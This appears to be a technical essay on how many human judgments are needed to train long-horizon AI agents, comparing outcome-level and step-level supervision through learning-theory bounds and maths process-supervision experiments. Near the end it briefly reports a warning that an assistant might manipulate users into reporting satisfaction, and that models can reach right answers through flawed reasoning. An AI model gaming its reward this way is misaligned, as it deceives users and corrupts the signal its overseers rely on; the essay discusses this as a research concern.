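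Their result is surprising because errors can cancel. A reward model might score the time-zone step 0.2 too high and a later step 0.2 too low. Its totals on the old data would be right, but it would misjudge a new policy that took only one of the two steps. Their *change of trajectory measure lemma* limits such errors. If $f = \hat r - r^*$ is the error on a single step and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors over a trajectory, then, up to logarithms,

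$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[f(\tau)^2] \lesssim H^3\, C_{\text{sa}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{off}}}[f(\tau)^2].$$

Small errors in the old totals therefore imply small errors in the new ones.

The proof uses the fact that the future depends only on the current state. Take a state that the old policy often reached, such as one in which the booking form works but sends no e-mails yet. What happens after that point is independent of how the agent got there. So the errors before and after it are independent too, and their variances add up:

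$$\text{Var}(f_{\text{before}} + f_{\text{after}} \mid s) = \text{Var}(f_{\text{before}} \mid s) + \text{Var}(f_{\text{after}} \mid s).$$

If the errors in the totals hardly vary, neither the error before the state nor the error after it can vary much. Every route into the state must have nearly the same error, because the later steps can't cancel a different error for each route. A constant shift may remain, for example if everything before the state is scored 0.2 too high and everything after it 0.2 too low, but it cancels for the new policy too. The argument fails only at states that the old policy rarely visited, and the new policy visits those at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the old one did.

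This result may not help with language-model agents. In the usual token-by-token description of a language model, the state is all the text so far, so two different histories never lead to the same state. The final state contains the whole trajectory, and Jia and colleagues note that $C_{\text{sa}}$ essentially turns into $C_{\text{traj}}$. Avoiding this requires a description of the state that leaves out history that no longer matters. For the booking system, the current files on the server might be enough, without the log of every edit. If the agent's plans and earlier findings exist only in the log, there may be no such short description.

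### The worst case

The exponent of 3 is higher than necessary. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a sharper lemma by Yuan and colleagues, which has a factor of $H$ instead of $H^3$. With that factor in the argument for fitting the reward model, $N$ is proportional to $H$, as long as $C$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ stay fixed.

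However, they prove that some tasks require on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ judgments, whatever method the learner uses. (They write $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ because their totals run from 0 to $H$.) Their hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions.

A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose the better action at each step raises the client's probability of accepting the work by $\Delta$. Detecting a difference of $\Delta$ between two acceptance rates takes about $1/\Delta^2$ verdicts. A learner that misses the difference at every step loses about $H\Delta$ in total. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon$, it has to detect differences as small as $\varepsilon/H$, which takes about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ verdicts. Each verdict provides some information about every step, so the learner can use the same verdicts for all of them. (In longer chains, an early step's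 effect on the outcome may also fade, which is the subject of *The Critical Horizon* (2026).)

For 400 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 16 million verdicts. Ten times as many steps would require 100 times as many verdicts. Ren and Xie also give a method that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, provided its candidate models can represent the true rewards and values.

They compare this with a known lower bound for learning from step-by-step rewards, which is smaller by one factor of $H$. That bound is on the number of trajectories, though, and a person who scores every step makes $H$ judgments per trajectory. If a method achieves the lower bound, the total number of judgments is again of order $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. In this worst case, judging steps and judging whole trajectories take about the same number of judgments, so which takes less time overall depends on the time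 per judgment.

Real tasks may be easier than the chain, which has 400 unrelated choices that all matter equally. In the booking system, a few decisions probably account for most of the quality, and what the learner finds out about time zones in one part of the code applies to the rest.

### Advantages as step rewards

A learner that can restart the agent in the middle of a task can estimate the value of a step from final results. It lets a fixed policy $\mu$ finish the task several times from the same point and averages the scores. $V^\mu(s)$ is the average reward still to come from state $s$, and $Q^\mu(s,a)$ is the same average if the agent takes action $a$ first. The difference, $A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$, is called the *advantage* and measures how much better the action is than what $\mu$ would usually do.

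Jia and colleagues prove that advantages can replace the true step rewards. They rely on the identity

$$J(\pi) = J(\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest sum of advantages also has the highest total reward. This is true for any $\mu$, even a bad one.

Some published methods for language models use $Q$ instead, which can favour the wrong policy. $Q$ includes all the reward still to come, so adding up $Q$-values counts a delayed reward once for every step up to and including the one where it arrives. Suppose an agent with two steps can either deliver a system worth 1 point immediately and then do nothing, or prepare first and deliver a system worth 0.6 points at the second step. The $Q$-values add up to $1 + 0 = 1$ for the first plan and $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$ for the second, so training would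 favour the worse plan. If $\mu$ always follows the second plan, the advantages add up to 0.4 for the first plan and 0 for the second, which ranks them correctly. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which using $Q$ loses at least a third of the maximum total.

Estimating advantages saves human time only if a program can score the results. With eight continuations from each of 400 steps, one trajectory produces 3,200 finished systems. Automatic tests can check them all, but an engineer who had to try each one would be far better off judging the 400 steps directly.

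### When the agent collects its own data

A fixed collection of attempts may not include the actions that a better policy needs. In online learning, the agent makes new attempts as it improves, and people judge those. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that

$$N = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

judgments suffice, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage that the best possible dataset for the task would have, so it depends on the task and the policies under consideration, not on the data someone happened to collect. The number $d$ measures how complex the learner's candidate models are.

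The bound assumes that $C_{\text{cov}}$ is small and that the candidate models include the true rewards and the true values of actions. The learner must also be able to represent the result of working backwards one step from any of its value estimates. Developers can't easily check these conditions for a large neural network. Chen, Jia and colleagues also show that without suitable conditions, the number of judgments needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

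One of the three factors of $H$ comes from how the agent collects data. In each round, it makes one attempt for every $h$ from 1 to $H$, following its current policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. For the 400-step job, one round therefore requires 400 judged attempts. If actions have no random effects, a simpler method needs only one attempt per round, but its guarantee requires on the order of $H^4$ rounds.

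The method also fits its reward model and its value estimates together, whereas developers more commonly fit a reward model first and then train the agent on it. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that an online learner using the more common approach can fail however many judgments it gets, because an error in the reward model may lead the agent to situations where it collects no data that would correct the error.

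| Source | Setting | Power of $H$ in the guarantee | Judgments when $H$ grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Total scores, fixed number of states | 1 | 10 times |
| Ren and Xie | Total scores, existing data | 2 | 100 times |
| Jia and colleagues | Total scores, existing data | 3 | 1,000 times |
| Chen, Jia and colleagues | Total scores, new data | 3 | 1,000 times |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Good-or-bad labels, fixed list of features | 4 | 10,000 times |

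The table's entries differ partly because each analysis holds different things fixed, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Only the entry for Ren and Xie has a matching lower bound. If the time needed to judge a trajectory is proportional to its length, total judging time in Ren and Xie's worst case grows 1,000-fold when $H$ grows tenfold.

### Comparing two attempts

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. Developers fit reward models to such choices using the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which only the difference in score matters. Under this model, a comparison is most informative when the two attempts are about equally good. If their scores differ by $x$, estimating $x$ with a standard error of half a point takes about $4/\sigma'(x)$ comparisons, where $\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$.

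| Difference in score | How often the better attempt wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

When the difference is 10 points, the worse attempt wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a thousand comparisons, the better attempt will almost certainly win every time, and a difference of 8 or 12 would explain that result just as well.

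For this reason, older bounds grow exponentially with the range of possible scores. The comparison version of Jia and colleagues' theorem has an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$ in the error, where $V$ is the range of the total scores. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows as $V^2e^{4V}$, and going from $V=1$ to $V=5$ multiplies it by about 220 million. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because in this model a one-point difference always gives the better attempt a 73% chance of winning. If every step can widen the gap between the best and worst attempts by the same amount, $V$ grows with $H$, and the bound grows exponentially with the length of the task.

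Learners that can ask for new comparisons can avoid the exponential dependence, which Jia and colleagues call a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a method for this in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their method compares each new answer with one from a partner model. If the partner is always the weak model that training started from, even mediocre answers soon win almost every time, and the comparisons no longer show which answers are best. The method therefore trains against one partner for a while, makes the improved model the next partner, and repeats this about $V$ times. Each stage improves on the previous partner by at least a fixed amount until the partner is good enough for close comparisons. The total number of comparisons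 is of order $dV^7/\varepsilon^2$, again ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features in their preference model.

Even with a seventh power, doubling the range multiplies the bound by 128. In practice, the gain was small. Chen, Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, using another model in place of human judges. After three rounds, their method had a win rate of 73.3% on new questions like those used in training, compared with 72.4% for a standard method. A separate test supports their explanation more clearly. Between the second and third rounds, the scores of the trained model's answers hardly changed when one answer in each pair always came from the original model, but changed much more when both came from the current model.

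The proof covers single answers to a question, with conversations of several turns left to future work. Chen, Jia and colleagues and Ren and Xie show that, for long tasks, comparisons can give bounds with the same powers of $H$ they found for scores. These bounds still contain separate factors for the comparison model, so the powers of $H$ alone don't determine how many comparisons a long task needs.

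### Judging a trajectory in segments

A judge can also divide a trajectory into segments and give a verdict on each. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied this for tasks with few enough states to list. Liu and colleagues later extended the theory to tasks with very many states, assuming that rewards and transitions depend linearly on $d$ known features. They divide $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and consider two kinds of feedback. The judge either gives each segment a numerical score, equal to its total reward plus noise, or answers yes or no, where the probability of yes is $\sigma$ applied to that total.

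For yes-or-no answers, the number of segments matters enormously. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$ per step and the learner knows how actions change the state, the regret after $K$ attempts is at least of order

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d\sqrt{Km}.$$

The exponential has the same cause here as it does with lopsided comparisons. A long segment's total can be so high that the answer is almost always yes, even if some of its steps were poor.

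Dividing by $K$ and setting the average loss to $\varepsilon$, measured in reward points, gives the number of attempts, and multiplying by $m$ gives the number of judgments. For a task with 40 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the results are as follows, in multiples of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ and without constants:

| Segments ($m$) | Steps per segment | Attempts | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 485 million | 485 million |
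| 2 | 20 | 44,000 | 88,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 594 | 2,375 |
| 10 | 4 | 74 | 739 |
| 20 | 2 | 54 | 1,087 |
| 40 | 1 | 66 | 2,638 |

Ten segments require the fewest judgments in this example. Judging every step takes more than three times as many, but far fewer than judging only the whole task. The best number of segments for an actual method may differ, because the guarantee Liu and colleagues prove for their method contains further factors.

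When judges give numerical scores, the number of segments hardly affects the regret, which is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ whether they score the whole trajectory or each step. More segments provide more scores, but each score covers fewer steps and contains less information about the total, and the two effects cancel. Ten scores per attempt would take ten times as many judgments for almost no gain. This result depends on judges being able to score long pieces of work without their errors growing faster than the model assumes. Judges who can only say whether the work is acceptable have much more reason to divide it up.

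Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where each segment ends. In their analysis, this does not substantially help with yes-or-no answers, and equal segments give the best guarantee. A person may still judge a segment faster if it ends when the booking form first works rather than after exactly 40 steps, but that would reduce the time per judgment $c$, not the number of judgments.

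## When does judging only the final result stop being enough?

The guarantees for whole-task judgments let $N$ grow as a fixed power of the number of steps. If their assumptions fail, $N$ can grow exponentially, and a slightly longer task may become impossible to learn from final verdicts alone. This can happen for four reasons, each with a different remedy: almost every attempt fails, early mistakes don't show in the result, the scores of different steps cancel in the total, or the learner can't see what the agent did.

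### Almost every attempt fails

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the booking system. An attempt with $H$ steps then succeeds with probability $q = p^H$. A pass-or-fail verdict on it carries

$$h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of information on average. This is one bit if passing and failing are equally likely, and almost nothing if the verdict is predictable. For an agent that gets 99% of its steps right:

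| Steps | Chance of success | Attempts per success | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 1.8% | 56 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 0.0007 |

An engineer who spends half an hour on each attempt at the 1,000-step task would need almost 12,000 hours on average to find one that works.

Real success rates fall more slowly than $p^H$ implies. On tasks ten times as long as a model's time horizon, $p^H$ gives a success rate of $0.5^{10}$, or 0.1%, whereas METR's fitted curve gives about 12%. One reason is that agents can repair some of their mistakes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an average over easy and impossible tasks falls slowly even if success on each kind of task falls fast. The average can be misleading for training, because a verdict that is always "fail" carries no information, and GPT-5 failed every attempt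 on a third of the tasks near its time horizon.

A verdict carries the most information when the success rate is 50%, and even then it carries only one bit, however long the attempt was. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. Each token provides up to 16 bits early in pre-training and about 3 bits later. Ord estimates that an agent in 2025 produced about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, and then received at most one bit. This is roughly a millionth as much information per token as pre-training provides. For projects that last a month, Ord quotes the software engineer Steve Newman, who calls one bit of learning per month "a slow way to make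 progress."

Ord counts bits per unit of computing, but we can also count them per hour of human work. If the engineer takes three hours and 20 minutes to read a 400-step log, the verdict provides at most 0.3 bits per hour. At the same reading speed, a 4,000-step log lowers that limit to 0.03 bits per hour. If the engineer instead tries out the finished product for half an hour, the verdict provides up to two bits per hour.

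The number of verdicts needed for learning grows exponentially because success becomes rare, not because of the one-bit limit alone. Picking the right reward model out of a million candidates takes about 20 bits, which could take as few as 20 verdicts at one bit each. When success is so rare that each verdict provides only 0.0007 bits, it takes at least 29,000.

Successful training runs also seem to need little information. In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. The verdicts on these attempts contained at most one bit each, or about 320,000 bits in total. From this figure, the researchers expected that training a small add-on with 3 million parameters would work as well as training the whole model, and it did. A program checked the answers.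 If a person had spent half an hour on each one, the checking would have taken 160,000 hours, or a year's work for 80 people.

Ord cautions that he calculates only a ceiling on what a model can learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. A reply, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), argues that the bits in a verdict are worth more because they concern exactly what the developer wants, while most of the information in pre-training concerns things like the exact wording of a sentence. One piece of evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well than training it on the verdicts, although imitation provides far more bits. Training on verdicts can also bring large gains within a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes within ten.

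The reply's author calls the explanation speculative but agrees with Ord's side that training fails if almost no attempt succeeds. Developers therefore first train the model on examples of similar work, until it succeeds often enough to learn from verdicts on the final result. In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests other ways to keep the success rate near 50%. Developers can make the tasks harder as the model improves, let it play against an equally strong opponent, or score it on an easier partial goal.

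A successful example provides much more information than a verdict. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about a debate among AI researchers, shows that a successful attempt carries $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits if the model would produce one with probability $\alpha$. For the 1,000-step task, this is 14.5 bits, the same as 21,000 verdicts. But to get that example, either an expert has to do the task or the model has to make about 23,000 attempts, in which case the information per attempt is as low as with verdicts. Repeated attempts at the same question can add even less. If a question has one right answer, 16 attempts provide at most $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits in total, because a second copy of a wrong answer adds nothing.

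The polynomial guarantees don't help with rare success because they are proportional to the coverage $C$. On the 1,000-step task, the current policy reaches the last step without a mistake only once in 23,000 attempts, while a flawless policy always does. So $C$ is at least 23,000, and each additional 1,000 steps multiplies it by another 23,000. If the agent can repair its mistakes, $C$ can be much smaller.

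Partial credit makes the scores informative again, but it can give high scores to attempts that end with the wrong result. Seyed Emadi analyzes this problem in *The Critical Horizon*. If each step is 99% likely to be correct, a 100-step attempt has 99 correct steps on average, but only 37% of attempts have no errors. Emadi had a language model solve 50 grade-school maths problems and found that 16% of its solutions had at least 80% of their steps right but the wrong final answer.

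Training only for flawless attempts has the opposite problem. If each of $H$ steps has the same chance $p$ of being correct, a small improvement in $p$ raises the expected number of correct steps by $H$ times that improvement, but raises the chance of a flawless attempt by only $Hp^{H-1}$ times. At 95% accuracy over 100 steps, $p^{H-1}$ is about 0.006, so the training signal almost disappears. Emadi suggests starting with partial credit and shifting gradually towards all-or-nothing scoring as the agent improves.

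### Early mistakes leave no trace in the result

A verdict can also carry a full bit of information but almost none about the early steps. Suppose the agent is always either on track or off track, and each step has a 4% chance of changing this, because the agent breaks something that worked or fixes something that didn't. An agent that is on track with 50 steps to go succeeds 50.8% of the time, compared with 49.2% for one that is off track. Half of all attempts succeed, so the verdict carries a full bit, but it provides almost no information about whether the agent was on track 50 steps before the end.

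Emadi describes this fading using the $\chi^2$-divergence, which measures how easily two probability distributions can be told apart. When the divergence is small, telling them apart takes roughly $1/\chi^2$ samples. Each later step keeps at most a fraction $\eta$ of the divergence, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. For the agent above, $\eta = (1 - 2\times 0.04)^2 \approx 0.85$.

Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the states right after step $t$, depending on whether the agent did that step correctly. At most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of this remains in the verdict. To tell the two cases apart from verdicts alone, with a total error probability of at most $\varepsilon$, we need at least

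$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

verdicts. With $n$ verdicts, we can therefore judge only steps within a certain distance of the end. Emadi calls this distance the *critical horizon*. Ignoring the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, it is

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

His example is a semiconductor factory with 50 production stages that tests only finished wafers. With $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 test wafers, the critical horizon is $\ln(2000)/\ln(1/0.85) = 7.60/0.163 \approx 47$ stages, so the factory can't reliably trace faults to the first few stages. Doubling the number of wafers would extend the horizon by only about four stages. With the same $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$, tracing faults to the first step of the 400-step booking system would take about $10^{29}$ verdicts.

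These results depend heavily on $\eta$:

| $\eta$ | Critical horizon with 10,000 verdicts | Steps gained by doubling the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 47 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 72 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 756 | 69 |

If $\eta$ is 0.99, all 400 steps are within reach. In the on-track example, this means a 0.25% chance of changing track at each step instead of 4%. Emadi largely leaves estimating $\eta$ from data to future work, so we don't know which row describes an agent that writes software.

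Fading is less harmful than these figures suggest, because an early mistake can go undetected in the verdicts only if it hardly changes them. In the factory example, a mistake at the critical horizon changes the success rate by at most half a percentage point, and earlier mistakes change it even less. The effects of all the steps beyond that point add up to at most about six percentage points, however long the process is. A developer who wants more successful attempts therefore loses little by ignoring those steps.

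Judging only the final result stops being enough when the verdict misses something important. Suppose that at step 20 the agent left patient records readable by anyone, and the engineer's tests don't check who can read them. The mistake doesn't affect the verdict, so no number of verdicts will reveal it.

Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues' polynomial guarantee to coverage growing exponentially with length in his setting. This is true if mistakes can't be repaired, in which case the problem is again that success is rare. But in the on-track example, both states are common and $C$ is only about 2. Both results can then hold, because the guarantee is about finding a policy that scores nearly as well as the best one, while Emadi's bound is about deciding whether one particular step was right.

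His bound also assumes that the learner uses only the verdicts. A learner that can recognize "on track" and "off track" in the logs could use unjudged attempts to estimate how often one turns into the other. It would then need verdicts only to find out which state leads to success. Recognizing the states is difficult, though, because nothing in a log marks a missing time zone as a mistake.

Having the agent finish the task many times from the same point helps only to a limited extent. If the results of $W$ such attempts have correlation $\rho$, they are worth

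$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. With $\rho = 0.2$, ten attempts are worth 3.6, and 500 are worth 5. Even this fivefold gain would extend the factory's critical horizon by only ten stages. On grade-school maths problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and the value of extra attempts levelled off at 2.2.

However, attempts that start from the same point with fresh randomness are independent given that point, so running more of them keeps improving the estimate of how good that point is. The limit applies when a developer wants to know whether a certain kind of step is good in general, because 500 attempts from one point contain only one example of that step.

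### Where to put checkpoints

With checkpoints, information about a step only has to last until the next checkpoint, so the hardest step to judge is the one furthest from its next checkpoint. Emadi proves that if every step degrades the information equally, even spacing is best for that hardest step. With $m$ evenly spaced checkpoints, the longest gap is $H/(m+1)$, rounded up.

For the booking system, with $\eta = 0.85$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ as before, his bound gives these minimum numbers of judgments, again ignoring the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^2$:

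| Steps between judgments | Judgments per attempt | Attempts | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | $9\times10^{28}$ | $9\times10^{28}$ |
| 100 | 4 | 57 million | 230 million |
| 40 | 10 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 129 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 80 | 11 | 900 |
| 1 | 400 | 6 | 2,400 |

The total is lowest when the gap between checkpoints is about $1/\ln(1/\eta)$, or six steps. The number of attempts rises sharply with longer gaps, while with shorter ones the engineer spends time on judgments that add little. Wider gaps are better if a judgment at a checkpoint takes much longer than a final verdict.

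If the number of attempts stays fixed, the gap between checkpoints must stay fixed too, and the number of checkpoints grows in proportion to $H$. With 10,000 attempts, the 400-step task needs at least 8 checkpoints and a 4,000-step task needs at least 85. If the number of attempts instead grows as a power of $H$, the gap can grow only in proportion to $\log H$, so the number of checkpoints must still grow at least as fast as $H/\log H$. In the cost formula, this corresponds to an exponent $a$ of about 1 for the judgments within each attempt.

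Uneven spacing can require far fewer checkpoints if some steps blur the information more than others. Emadi's method adds up $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ along the task and places each checkpoint as late as the number of attempts allows. Suppose the agent keeps rewriting its design during the first 100 steps, with $\eta = 0.8$, and then works more steadily, with $\eta = 0.95$. With 10,000 attempts, the method places checkpoints after steps 34, 68, 108 and 256. Even spacing would need 11 to keep every step within reach.

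In a simulated 20-step process with three checkpoints, Emadi found that spacing the checkpoints evenly made the worst-case error 40 to 47% lower than spacing them randomly or bunching them near the start or end. But he built the simulations to satisfy the assumptions of his theorems, so they mainly confirm his calculations. His only tests with a language model used grade-school maths, where solutions are far shorter than an agent's log and the model can't check its work by running it.

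### Step scores that cancel in the total

Even a two-step task can require exponentially many verdicts. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove this for a task where the learner already knows how actions change the state, and the reward depends on $d$ features through a known kind of formula with unknown weights. If a judge scores both steps, existing methods find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. If the judge gives only the total score, any method needs $e^{\Omega(d)}$ attempts, a number that grows at least exponentially with $d$.

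An invented example shows how a total can hide so much. The agent chooses a direction $a$ in $d$-dimensional space, and there is one best direction $\theta$, which it doesn't know. Let $x$ be the cosine of the angle between them, so that $x = 1$ for a perfect choice. The scores for the two steps are

$$r_1 = \frac{1 + x}{4}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{1 - \min(x, \tfrac12)}{4}.$$

The first score rises steadily as the agent gets closer to $\theta$, so a learner that sees it can work out $\theta$ from a few well-chosen directions. But the total is

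$$r_1 + r_2 = \frac12 + \frac{\max(x - \tfrac12,\, 0)}{4}.$$

The total is exactly 0.5 unless the agent's choice is within 60 degrees of $\theta$. A random direction is that close about once in 20 million tries in 100 dimensions, and about once in 50 trillion in 200 dimensions. Every other attempt gets the same total, so the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer to $\theta$.

Shortening the task wouldn't help, because the difficulty comes from the number of features. The polynomial guarantee for online learning fails here because no dataset of reasonable size covers all the directions a policy might choose, which makes $C_{\text{cov}}$ grow exponentially with $d$. If each step's reward were a weighted sum of known features, the total would be too, and the learner could find the weights from the totals.

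Something similar could happen in the booking system if a change improves the code but temporarily breaks a feature that patients use. A client who sees only the product would notice no improvement until the agent had finished several such changes, while a reviewer of the code could notice each one. Exact cancellation in every direction is much less likely in real software than in a proof.

### A total without a log

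The polynomial guarantees also assume that the learner has the full log of every attempt. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies a learner that chooses a policy and sees only the total reward, not the states the agent went through. With $A$ possible actions, on some tasks any method has regret of at least about $A^{H/2}\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ attempts, even if each step has only two possible states. Keeping the average loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $A^H/\varepsilon^2$ attempts.

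With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this means about 100 million attempts for 20 steps and 100 trillion for 40. Zhuo and colleagues cite a result by Efroni and colleagues showing that learners that also see the log have regret at most of order $HkA\sqrt{T}$, where $k$ is the number of states per step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives 640,000 attempts for 20 steps and 2.6 million for 40, but the method takes too much computation to be practical.

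A combination lock with 20 two-way switches shows why the log is so valuable. The agent sets the switches in order, and after one wrong setting, no later setting can open the lock. A learner who sees only whether the lock opens may have to try all $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. With a log of the mechanism's state after each switch, the learner can see when later settings stopped making a difference, and can then find the right settings one at a time, in about 40 attempts.

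Zhuo and colleagues also give a method whose regret is roughly $(Ak)^H\sqrt{T}$, so the exponential growth, though unavoidable in general, is no worse than this. Their method's regret is much lower on tasks where the state can only move in one direction. Suppose a clinic has two vacancies and interviews 20 candidates, deciding on each before seeing the next. The state is the number of vacancies left, which never rises. For such tasks, the regret is roughly $(HA)^k\sqrt{T}$, which is a fixed power of $H$ when $k$ is fixed. In simulated selection problems of this kind, their method did about as well as a standard method that saw every state and reward.

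Developers who train their own agents normally keep the logs. A company could lack them if it adjusts an agent it rents from another firm and sees only the finished work, or if part of the agent's work happens on an outside system that keeps no record. An incomplete log can cause the same problem if it leaves out the states that explain why an attempt failed.

### Which problem long agent tasks have

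For agents that build software or carry out projects, rare success is probably the most common of these problems. It occurs whenever a task is too hard for the current agent, even if the reward is ordinary and the logs are complete. It is worse for language models, because their state-action coverage is usually about as bad as their trajectory coverage.

But the problem can disappear as models improve. As success on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the information in a verdict grew from about 0.17 bits to 0.98. Longer tasks will again have low success rates, but developers can avoid most of the exponential growth in oversight by choosing tasks the agent already completes fairly often.

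The effects of early steps probably fade in long agent tasks too, but how much depends on how often agents undo or repair their earlier work. An agent that keeps testing its code will repair many early mistakes, which makes them harder to trace and less important. But an early choice of database may shape everything that follows, so its effect can still be visible in the result after thousands of steps.

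Before paying for thousands of judgments, a developer can judge 50 attempts at a task to check whether success is rare. If all 50 fail, the success rate is probably below 6%, and each further judgment will provide less than a third of a bit of information on average. The agent will then probably learn more from easier tasks or a few expert demonstrations than from further judgments.

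## Is it cheaper to judge each step?

A reviewer who has to read the whole log to reach a verdict can mark the first bad step in almost no extra time, and training can then use the location of the mistake as well as the verdict. If a program can check the finished work, the verdict takes no human time, so all the time people spend labelling steps is extra. Most experiments on process supervision use maths problems, whose answers a program can check. These experiments measure how much step labels help, but we have to work out separately how much human time the labels take.

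### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 7,100 grade-school word problems. The most outcome-based version attempted each problem 96 times and learned from the attempts that ended in the right number. The most process-based version learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

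At test time, each model made 96 new attempts per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one. The researchers counted wrong final answers and had people look for mistakes in solutions with the right answer.

| Model learned from | Attempt picked by | Wrong final answer | Right answer, but a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
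| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to almost equally many wrong answers, although a final answer is only one to four tokens long and a written solution is hundreds of tokens long. The quality of the reasoning differed much more. One solution had the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but included the false step that there are two days in a day. The percentages in the last column are rough because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake and 22.8% if one was enough.

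To label the steps, annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Every step before that mistake counted as correct and every later step as wrong. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions, about six times the number of decisions people made, because each solution needed only one mark.

The reward model trained on final answers also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they used this reward model to train the outcome-based model further, the rate of wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human step labels. They warn that maths may be unusual because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong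 answer. In other kinds of tasks, bad conduct can improve the result, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

### 800,000 step labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. People read solutions to competition maths problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

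The researchers tested only how well different reward models could pick a correct solution out of many, and didn't further train the model that wrote the solutions. With the reward model trained on step labels, they solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, picking the best of 100 solutions with the same reward model gave 72.9% correct answers, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

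These figures don't isolate the effect of step labels. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, and the one trained on final answers had about ten times as many. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their best step-level reward model in place of human judges to label the same sets of solutions, both step by step and as a whole. Smaller reward models trained on the step labels did better at every dataset size than those trained on the whole-solution labels. Since the judge and the solutions were the same, the advantage must come from the information about where the first mistake is.

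This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. They had relatively few step labels, and in OpenAI's data, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

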